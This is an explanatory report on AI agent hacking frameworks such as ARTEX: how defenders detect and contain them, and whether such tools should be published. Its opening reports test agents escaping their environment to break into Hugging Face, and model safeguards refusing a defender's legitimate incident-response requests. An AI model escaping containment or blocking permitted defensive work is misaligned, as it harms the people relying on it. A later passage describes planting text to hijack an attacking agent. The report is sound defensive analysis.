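Strict refusals can leave defenders without help during an incident. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in by OpenAI test agents that had escaped from their test environment. Axios reports that the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. Anthropic lists responding to a break-in as a benign use of Fable 5, so by that standard the refusals were mistakes. Such mistakes are easy to make because an investigator has to show the model what the attacker did.

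Refusals also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker can switch to another model and try again tomorrow, but a company with an intruder in its network may not have time to do the same.

Providers reply that vetted defenders can have more capable or less restricted models. Anthropic says its partners in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. OpenAI has a separate model for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) says OpenAI made it "more permissive and capable" in June.

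Zhipu objects that vetting leaves a few companies in control of tools that small security teams and open-source developers also need. It claims its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Both companies' totals show that such models can help defenders, although finding a flaw doesn't protect people until someone fixes it.

Vetted access works reasonably well for planned jobs. Nadia can apply weeks before she tests the pottery shop, and a large company can have its security staff approved in advance. It is much less useful to a shop owner who discovers a break-in on a Sunday evening and has never heard of a verification programme.

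## How can defenders detect and stop these intrusions?

Agents produce a lot of conspicuous activity, so defenders can often detect one but may have only minutes to stop it. The best-supported defences are old ones, such as installing patches and dividing up networks, because the agents mostly use old techniques. When an agent gets past those defences, an organisation may need software that automatically isolates a machine before anyone reads the alert.

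### Speed in exchange for stealth

Zeljka Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, writes that the frameworks currently give up stealth for speed. Their many attempts show up in the target's logs. Sometimes the damage is visible without logs, as when some of the attacks seen by Britain's NCSC caused downtime (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

The noise helps only defenders who can react to it. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, whom Zorz cites, points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take an important system offline takes an hour. Defenders had this problem before the frameworks existed. Google reports that criminals who break into a network sometimes hand access to a second group in less than 30 seconds, so an alert that looks minor can become a serious break-in almost at once.

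### What an agent leaves behind

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* describes campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked for Unit 42, in which the agents used standard tools in ways that left distinctive traces. Defenders can look for those traces, but searching for unusual hacking tools won't help much.

One such trace is a fast run of commands that keeps changing direction. *ARTEX Intrusions*, by the security company Huntress, describes more than 270 commands in an hour, about one every 13 seconds. A person could keep up that pace for a few minutes, but hardly for an hour while reading each result. A simple script could go much faster but wouldn't keep changing direction.

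OffSeq's *ARTEX and AI-Powered Red Teaming Tools* (2026), a machine-written summary of an earlier Unit 42 report, adds another trace, a repeated pattern of thinking and then acting. The table combines these traces with those CISA tells organisations to watch for.

| Trace | Why an agent leaves it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of requests or commands | Several workers act at once | A penetration test, a scanner, a backup job |
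| Many methods tried in a row | The model plans again after each failure | A penetration test, a patient human intruder |
| Passwords checked soon after discovery | Each password opens new things to try | A penetration test |
| Pauses between bursts | The model is choosing its next action | A test with an agent, an employee using an AI assistant |
| Connections to unfamiliar outside servers | The agent fetches tools, receives orders or sends out data | A penetration test, new software |
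| Security software switched off | The agent is avoiding detection | Maintenance, or a test that allows it |
| The framework's own task numbers | The agent copies them into its commands | A test with the same framework |

A legitimate test can produce all of these traces. The task numbers are good evidence of which framework is running, but they don't show whether anyone authorized its use, and an attacker can edit the program to remove them.

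Defenders therefore need information from outside the logs, such as their testers' addresses and working hours. Nadia should also keep a record of everything her agent does at the bakery. If a real attacker struck on the afternoon of her test, the owner could compare her record with the bakery's logs and investigate any activity missing from her record.

Some parts of an attack leave no trace on the target. Cisco Talos found that frameworks such as Hephaestus use Censys and Shodan, where an agent can look up a company's exposed servers without contacting the company. The frameworks also use residential proxies, which send the attacker's traffic through ordinary home connections.

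Those proxies make it harder to block attackers by address. The attacker behind ARTEX-Harvester used more than 220 addresses against one target. OffSeq recommends blocking the servers that run the frameworks, and reports that Unit 42 found more than 600 hosts with ARTEX and 1,300 with CyberStrikeAI. But another search published the same week found more than 1,400 copies of ARTEX, so neither list can be complete.

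### The official advice, and what it does to the loop

CISA published its advice on 30 November 2026 with help from Canada's Cyber Centre. Most of the measures it recommends interfere with part of the agent's loop of planning, acting and reading results.

The first measure is to limit what faces the internet, which gives the agent less information to plan with. If the pottery shop had taken down its old test site, Nadia's agent would never have found the backup file. Roth calls this approach "defensive minimalism" and wants organisations to expose only what people need for their jobs. His reasoning, as Zorz explains it, resembles TrustedSec's: agents are cheap to run, so attackers can use them to search anyone's forgotten web addresses, old versions of code and archived pages. An organisation can't always remove such copies, so it should also change any password that ever appeared in them.

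Patching a flaw makes the agent's attempt to exploit it fail. CISA wants organisations to fix the highest-risk flaws first, and to consider removing a machine they can't patch promptly. A flaw that attackers are already exploiting in a public website should be fixed before one in a printer that only the office can reach. The order matters because attackers hit hundreds of organisations within four days of the PaperCut disclosure. Patches were one reason the FortiGate attacker's exploits mostly failed.

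The next defense is to use login methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys or hardware keys. These work only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything the attacker can reuse. If an agent finds a password and tries it, the login fails. CISA also advises removing older login methods, some of which accept a password alone. These measures don't protect the secret keys that programs use to identify themselves, like those from the Greek mail server.

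Limiting privileges reduces what an agent gains from a successful action. In *The FBI ARTEX Advisory and the Paths to Your Critical Systems*, Kohler (2026) argues that defenders should map the routes between accounts before an agent does, then cut them. Suppose 40 employees can use a shared computer that stores an IT worker's password, and the IT worker can control three servers. That makes 40 × 3 = 120 routes from an employee to a server, and removing the stored password closes them all. Kohler's company, SpecterOps, sells software that finds such routes.

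CISA applies the same rule to accounts that belong to software. In the ConnectWise attack, giving the backup service access only to what it backs up would probably have reduced the damage but not prevented the theft.

Dividing a network into separate parts limits what an agent can do, because a machine in one part can't contact most machines in the others. The best experimental evidence comes from Balassone's practice networks. The AI attacker lost every run on the divided network, though differences in the passwords may also have contributed.

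Storing logs on a separate, protected system stops an intruder with administrator rights from deleting the evidence and lets defenders see patterns that no single machine would show, though it doesn't break the loop. For example, five failed logins look like a forgotten password on one computer but like an attack when they occur on each of 40.

The final measure is a rehearsed containment plan, so that defenders can interrupt the agent's loop from outside. CISA advises naming the people who may carry out actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. They should also practise saving a machine's disk and memory before repairing it. At the schools in Kaspersky's investigation, disconnecting a machine would have cut off the implant, but the attackers' server would still have held the agent's record, including any passwords it had learned. Unless defenders also change those passwords,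 the attacker can resume from that record instead of starting over.

As general advice, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) also urges organisations to move from "reactive recovery to proactive containment", and Google warns that attackers target backups and login systems so that victims can't recover. Google also recommends behavioural analytics, software that learns how each system normally behaves and flags departures from it. This suits agents because they use familiar tools at an unusual pace.

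The evidence for basic security measures is strong, though much of it predates ARTEX. Mandiant found that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures, and didn't regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. After attacks with the frameworks rose in autumn 2026, the NCSC similarly judged that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, but that organisations that neglect the basics now have less room for error (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

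### A night at a furniture company

Larkfield Furniture, a hypothetical company, has 200 computers and an IT team that reads its alerts at 8:00 each morning. One Monday evening, an agent gets onto a designer's computer. It takes five hours to map the network and just under an hour to spread, much like the agent at the schools.

| Time | What the agent does | Morning team | Automatic isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
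| Monday 18:00 | Arrives on one computer | – | – |
| 18:10 | Sets off an alert with a burst of commands | The alert waits | Software disconnects the computer |
| 23:00 | Finishes the map and starts to spread | The alert waits | The agent is still cut off |
| Midnight | Controls 40 computers | The alert waits | The agent is still cut off |
| Tuesday 8:00 | Has had eight more hours to copy data | Reads the alert | The team examines one computer |

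The morning team would do better if the agent arrived at 5:00. If the team needs an hour to decide what to do, it must read the alert between ten minutes and four hours after the agent arrives to stop the agent before it spreads. That window lasts 3 hours and 50 minutes, so if every arrival time is equally likely, a single daily reading falls inside it about 16 per cent of the time (3.83 ÷ 24).

Checking the alerts every three hours, day and night, would always be soon enough for this agent but far too slow for the intruders at the internet provider, who had webshells on three more servers within 13 minutes of their first recovered command.

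Automatic isolation software will sometimes disconnect an uncompromised computer. If it does this twice a week and each mistake wastes two hours of work at $40 an hour, the false alarms cost 104 × $80 = $8,320 a year.

Suppose an agent that spreads costs Larkfield $200,000, and automatic isolation misses one intrusion in ten. The average loss per intrusion is $168,000 with the morning team (84 per cent of $200,000) and $20,000 with isolation. Isolation saves an average of $148,000 per intrusion, which outweighs the cost of its false alarms if Larkfield expects at least one intrusion about every 18 years.

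Automatic isolation is harder to justify for the server that takes all the company's orders. If two mistaken shutdowns a year cost $20,000 each, isolation saves money only if Larkfield expects an intrusion at least once every 3.7 years. The company might sensibly let software disconnect staff computers at once, but allow it only to block new outside connections from the order server until a manager on call decides whether to disconnect it.

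Attackers could also trigger false alarms on purpose so that the software shuts down the company's systems. Limiting how many machines it may disconnect without approval would reduce that risk, but could also leave a fast agent in control of some machines it had compromised.

Many organisations already use a simple form of automatic containment by locking an account after too many wrong passwords. These locks stopped most of Storm-0940's password guessing, though they may also have kept out the accounts' owners.

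Some evidence suggests that broader containment works in practice. Darktrace's *From click to command* describes intrusions on Mac computers in which several weak signs were convincing only when combined. In the clearest cases, automatic containment cut the outside connection before the attackers could make sustained use of it. Darktrace sells this kind of protection and the attacks didn't involve an AI agent, so the cases show that the method can work, but not how often it would stop ARTEX.

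### Decoys and unhelpful answers

A decoy is a fake file, account or machine that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder or a tester. Decoys therefore raise far fewer false alarms than rules that flag bursts of activity.

Decoys should work especially well against thorough attackers. Suppose Larkfield's files contain ten passwords, two of them decoys. A person who tries three at random has a 53 per cent chance of using at least one decoy, while an agent that tries all ten is certain to use one. However, the agent would on average try between two and three real passwords before reaching a decoy, so decoys are better for detecting intrusions than for preventing them.

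Defenders can also reveal less to an agent. OffSeq recommends generic error messages and silent throttling, which slows an attacker's requests without announcing it. Both interfere with the results the framework records. For example, a login page that replies "wrong password" reveals that the account exists. If every failure gets the same vague reply, the agent can't tell a wrong password from a missing account and may waste time on accounts that don't exist. Real customers get the vague replies too, and some will be confused by them.

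The reasoning is sound, but OffSeq gives no success rate. GPT-5.5 succeeded only partly in *AgentCyberRange*, whose test networks included decoys, but that result can't show how much the decoys contributed.

A more aggressive method is to plant text that the agent's model will read and act on. The two security teams showed that agents can be vulnerable to this when they turned ARTEX against its own operator. A harmless version might make the agent stop by falsely reporting that it had reached its goal. Running code on the attacker's server is riskier, because the server may belong to another victim and the defender could be committing unauthorised access, the same offence as the attacker. Hidden text can also mislead lawful visitors, including Nadia's agent.

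Attackers can adapt to all of these defences. They could have a second model check for hidden instructions, or tell their agents to avoid any password that looks too easy to find. Vapor Panda's operator was already asking which machines had security software before choosing where to work. But an agent that avoids easy passwords will ignore some real ones, and one that checks everything twice will be slower and use more tokens. A decoy can therefore help even if the agent recognises it, provided that the agent then treats the real files around it as possible decoys.

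### Using the same tools first

Organisations can run an agentic framework against their own systems and fix what it finds. OffSeq recommends this, and Mandiant says its testers already use AI-driven attack techniques in their work for customers.

There is good evidence that agents can find real weaknesses, as ARTEMIS did on the university network. It's less clear how many break-ins testing with them prevents, since that depends on whether the attacker's agent would find the same weaknesses as the defender's.

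A company has reason to test its network with these agents repeatedly and with more than one model, because a single run can miss weaknesses that an attacker's run finds. Suppose a network has ten weaknesses and each run has a 70 per cent chance of finding any given one. The company runs the agent once and fixes the seven it finds on average, leaving three. If the attacker's agent always finds the same seven, the company is now safe from it. If each run is independent, the attacker still has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of the remaining three (1 − 0.3³). Five independent runs by the company, with repairs after each, would leave only about a 2 per cent chance that any of the ten survived. Real runs are probably somewhere between identical and independent.

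Testing this way has its own dangers. A company that downloads ARTEX might get the backdoored copy, and an agent could disrupt the business it is supposed to protect. Testing a copy of the system first avoids some of the disruption but misses weaknesses that exist only on the live system.

Defenders can also use AI for less dangerous work. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) describes a product that turns a published threat report into checks for exposed systems, rules for detecting the attack and a ranked list of fixes. This could save an IT team hours of reading, though the description comes from the company that sells the product.

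Autonomous AI defenders have a more mixed record. The one in Balassone's experiments lost every run on the network with the weaker layout, and the attacker usually took over the defender's management software too. Software that can disconnect or repair any machine is a valuable target, so it needs the strictest protection in the network.

NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. It quotes security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An agent might discover in an hour that Larkfield's old order server is unsafe, but somebody still has to persuade the sales department to work without it while the IT team replaces it.

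## Should such tools be published, and does withdrawing them work?

Withdrawing a published framework has not worked so far. ThreatBook and ARTEX's author both took their code down in the autumn of 2026, and far more new copies of ARTEX appeared after its removal than before. It is less clear whether developers should publish such tools at all, because each release helps small security teams as well as criminals. Publishers have the most influence before the first release, since people who already have a copy can ignore any later restriction.

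### ThreatBook withdraws CyberStrikeAI

When ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in September 2026, it promised to keep the free version available. On 26 November, ThreatBook announced that it was discontinuing that version immediately and had permanently removed it from GitHub, along with related projects. ThreatBook said it did this because attackers worldwide were increasingly using AI penetration-testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI.

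Attackers' interest in the program was already public when ThreatBook bought it. Team Cymru had found a copy months earlier on a server linked to the FortiGate campaign. The program became more popular under its new owner, and by 10 October it had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars, about 800 more stars than in the purchase announcement.

The independent forks survived because ThreatBook could delete only its own copy. When the owner of a public project deletes the original, GitHub leaves the forks online.

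Because of the withdrawal, the free version no longer gets official updates, and newcomers who want it have to choose among strangers' copies. The withdrawal also removed a free alternative to ThreatBook's paid edition, so the company had a business reason to act as well as a safety reason. Nobody has published counts of running copies from before and after the withdrawal, so its effect on attacks is unknown.

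### ARTEX keeps spreading

ARTEX is a better test of whether withdrawal works, because researchers counted its copies. Autumn-27 removed the program from GitHub on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report on the South Korean thefts. In a statement quoted by Cox, Autumn-27 denied any connection with the attackers, called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent", and said ARTEX would become closed source and would no longer be updated.

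The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer searched records of the internet from 1 June to 24 November for ARTEX's console, the web page from which an operator controls the agents. Intezer found consoles at 8,427 internet addresses, of which 831 first appeared before ARTEX's removal and 7,596 after. New consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

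ARTEX kept spreading after the removal, but these figures don't show that the removal caused the growth. ARTEX was already spreading quickly. If July was as quiet as August, about 750 of the 831 earlier consoles must have appeared between the start of September and 8 October, or roughly 140 a week. Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the FBI then published reports on ARTEX within weeks of the removal, making many more people aware of it. The growth might have been just as fast, or faster, if Autumn-27 had left the code up.

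As with the CyberStrikeAI count, there are fewer operators than addresses. The median console stayed visible for eight days, and an operator who changed address that often between 8 October and 24 November would have used about six. In the extreme case where every operator did this, some 1,300 could account for all 7,596 addresses. Many of the consoles belonged to researchers and professional testers.

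Somebody published an English translation of ARTEX on GitHub the day the original came down. By 24 November the translation had nearly 18,500 stars and more than 6,900 forks, over five times as many forks as CyberStrikeAI had in October. On 20 November it gained a fork about every two minutes. The translation probably attracted people who would have struggled with the Chinese original, since about 19 per cent of the consoles with a readable title were in English.

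Cox (2026) describes asking several people who still distribute ARTEX on GitHub about requests to take it down. The title, *I'm not going to remove the repository*, quotes a refusal.

The publishers of the other three programs appear to have changed nothing in response to the attacks. Cisco Talos still linked to the official pages of HexStrike AI and PentAGI on 13 November, and Zorz still described Cairn as open source ten days later.

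### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Security professionals were arguing about publishing attack tools long before language models could hack. In 2003 the American researcher HD Moore released Metasploit, the collection of ready-made exploits that the agents in Luo's experiment depended on. Critics objected that it would help people who couldn't write an exploit themselves. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and, unlike ThreatBook, kept the free version available alongside a paid one. Many testers learn penetration testing with it, and criminals also use it.

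Cobalt Strike, a command-and-control program for professional testers, has been on sale since 2012. Its maker checks customers before selling them a licence, but criminals passed around pirated copies with the licence check removed. In 2020 the security company Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 servers controlling malicious software. About a quarter of them ran Cobalt Strike or Metasploit, with slightly more running Cobalt Strike even though anyone could download Metasploit.

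Cobalt Strike's owner, now called Fortra, later took action against pirated copies. In March 2023 a US court allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security group for healthcare organisations, to disrupt servers running those copies. In June 2024 police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to the companies that hosted them, which shut down 593 within a week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years.

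That is a large effect, although Fortra was measuring its own success and counted copies rather than attacks. Some attackers moved to other programs, several of them free, including AdaptixC2, which Cisco Talos found on the same servers as ARTEX.

The owners of the five frameworks would struggle to repeat Fortra's campaign. A pirated copy of Cobalt Strike infringes Fortra's copyright whoever runs it, so Fortra didn't need to prove that each server had been used in an attack. Copying an open-source program is legal, and the publisher normally can't withdraw the licence from people who already have it. Police could still shut down servers running ARTEX, but they would need evidence of a crime for each one.

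### The case for publishing

In 2021 Tavis Ormandy, then a security researcher at Google, defended the open release of attack code. He accepted that sharing tools with professionals also means sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

The first benefit is that small organisations can test themselves cheaply. Nadia may not qualify as the "verified enterprise" that ThreatBook now requires. In that case, she would lose the program by obeying the new rules, while a criminal could still download a fork. The exposed Cairn panels that Snorre linked to legitimate testers suggest that honest people do use these tools. However, no one has measured how many weaknesses small organisations have found and fixed with the five frameworks, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

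There is better evidence that publication lets outsiders study the tools. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026) describes setting up a copy of ARTEX, aiming it at their own company's website and finding ways to turn it against its operator. According to The Hacker News, ReversingLabs examined 184 copies built from 11 forks and found behavior that defenders can look for, such as agents replacing blocked addresses within minutes. Intezer could count the consoles because every version, including the translation and the renamed forks, shows the same small icon in the browser.

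Defenders could have learned some of this from attackers' servers, but having the program itself makes the work much easier. However, Joensen did not publish the findings until late November, more than four months after ARTEX's release and several weeks after Autumn-27 had promised to stop updating it.

Supporters of publication also argue that attackers would build their own tools anyway. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls free language models "extremely useful" for organising attacks and concludes that it's too late to keep this ability from criminals. The criminal in Google's September report and the attackers in the Italian campaign managed without any of the five frameworks, and withholding one program can't do much to stop attackers like these.

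But the argument is weaker for everyone else. Vapor Panda, an experienced group, presumably could have built something similar but still chose ARTEX. The beginners asking for lessons on Russian-language forums are even less likely to write their own. And thousands of people set up ARTEX consoles only after a free version existed.

### The case against

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, took the other side in the 2021 dispute over code for attacking Microsoft's Exchange email servers. A researcher had published the code after Microsoft released a patch. Hutchins argued that publishing a complete, working attack was reckless while tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched.

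His argument applies to the frameworks because they too save attackers work. Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* makes this point about CyberStrikeAI, which combines hacking tools and the AI that directs them in a single download. Most of those tools were already free, so the publisher contributed by putting them together.

That contribution can be large. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the American consulting company Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos completed the task, but the gap between the models closed when the testers added a cheap harness (the software around a model). The result also supports the other side, because attackers can build a cheap harness themselves.

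Ease of use seems to matter a lot to attackers. In 2020 Paul Litvak of Intezer studied 129 freely published hacking tools and found that both criminals and state-backed groups used them, but that fewer attackers used the complicated ones. He suggested that researchers deliberately make their tools harder to use. The five frameworks are instead easy to use, since the operator can start with a one-sentence instruction.

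Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into the websites of more than 100 companies while a security researcher watched. These appear to be the same attacks that slabb linked to Cairn. If the agents cost $3,000 and the hacker got into 100 companies, each break-in cost $30. A framework that someone else has already written and tested helps keep the cost that low.

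The other main objection is that attackers can benefit from a new tool sooner than defenders can. An attacker can download ARTEX and use it against a company the same afternoon. The company can download it just as quickly, but then has to fix the flaws it finds.

The case against publishing is strongest for a tool that is easy to start, runs a whole attack and appears when nothing similar is available. ARTEX was easy to start and ran a whole attack, but PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI were already public. Groups can also switch tools easily, as the attackers at the internet provider did. If only one of the five publishers had held back, attackers would still have had the other four programs. If all five had held back, many beginners would probably have had to wait, though perhaps only until another developer published a similar tool.

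### What GitHub and the law allow

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took down the Exchange attack code in 2021, and critics accused it of protecting its parent company. The dispute led GitHub to revise its policy that June to explicitly allow dual-use security tools and exploit research. The policy prohibits using GitHub to directly support an unlawful attack, for example by storing malware there for infected machines to download. GitHub may also restrict otherwise permitted code during an ongoing attack if attackers are delivering it to victims through the site, but the code's owner can appeal.

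Under these rules, most forks of ARTEX can probably stay on GitHub, because attackers download the code once and run it on their own servers, so victims' machines never fetch anything from GitHub. GitHub would have to change its policy before it could remove a framework solely because it is popular with criminals.

International law also leaves room for publication. The test of intent in Article 6 of the Budapest Convention was a compromise. The drafters considered covering only programs with no lawful use, but thought that would make the offence too hard to prove. They also rejected covering every program a criminal could use. Countries may opt out of the part about programs, as long as they still outlaw distributing passwords for use in crimes.

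Some national laws are stricter. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program while believing that it is likely to be used for computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't want it used that way. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a program has widespread legitimate uses, which would help someone who shares PentAGI. Someone who keeps distributing ARTEX after reading the FBI's warning about it would find it harder to deny having that belief, though a prosecutor would still have to prove it.

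CyberStrikeAI's first developer is in China, which has not joined the convention but has its own offence of supplying programs made specially for breaking into computers. No prosecutor is known to have charged any of the five publishers.

### Which limits survive a fork?

A publisher who wants to help testers but not criminals has several options between releasing everything and releasing nothing.

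| Limit | What happens when someone forks the program |
|---|---|
| Delayed release | The fork can't undo the delay, which has already happened |
| Vetted users | Nobody can lawfully fork a closed program, but copies can leak |
| Proof of permission | The fork's owner can delete the check |
| Built-in logging | The fork's owner can change it, but the agents need some record |
| Recognisable marks | They survive until someone removes them |
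| An essential part on the publisher's server | The fork doesn't work until someone replaces that part |

Delayed release works best for exploits, because defenders can install the patch before the exploit is published. There is no patch against a framework, but a delay could still help if the publisher gave the program to security companies first so that they could prepare ways to detect it. Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release, so even a two-month head start would have been useful.

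Vetting didn't keep Cobalt Strike away from criminals, but Fortra could later act against pirated copies because they were all illegal. ThreatBook could do the same with its closed edition, although attackers content with the last open version don't need to steal the new one.

Proof of permission could work much like the checks some online services already use to confirm who owns a website. The owner would put a code from the framework on the site, and the agent would not start until it found the code. This would stop strangers who hadn't altered the program, unless they had already gained enough control of the site to add the code themselves. The check would also be awkward for machines inside a company that have no public website.

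Checking only at the start isn't enough either. Joensen saw ARTEX start considering unrelated companies that resembled the target. An old web address can also keep a customer's name after another business has taken over the machine it leads to. If one of the pottery shop's forgotten addresses now led to a florist's server, Nadia's agent could attack the florist with what looked like valid permission. The framework would have to check every machine before the agent touched it, which Nadia has as much reason to want as the florist.

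CyberStrikeAI already included logging. Its project page, as quoted by The Hacker News, advertised "human oversight, evidence, and replay in one auditable workspace". Such records stay on the operator's server, so they help an honest tester explain what happened but don't restrain a criminal. They have helped investigators mainly when attackers left a server open, as in the Cairn campaign. Attackers can't easily do without the records, because the agents use them to plan. Sending a copy to the publisher would be more useful to the police, but someone could remove that feature in a fork, and few honest customers would want another company to store a list of their weaknesses.

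Recognisable marks are easy to remove, but in practice they last. ARTEX's icon remained in a translated version and at least two renamed forks, and about three-quarters of the exposed consoles also kept another default setting that made them easier to find. Litvak had recommended leaving unusual values in published tools for this reason. The method catches careless attackers, but it stops working on anyone who learns about it and edits the code.

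A publisher keeps the most control by running an essential part of the program on its own server. For example, it could release the tools and the web page but run the planner itself, for users with accounts. It could then check users' identities, watch for attacks and close accounts, as the companies behind closed AI models do. However, testers would have to trust the publisher with their customers' data, and the program would no longer be fully open source. The protection would also last only while the planner was hard to replace, and a competent programmer could write a basic one using a downloadable model.
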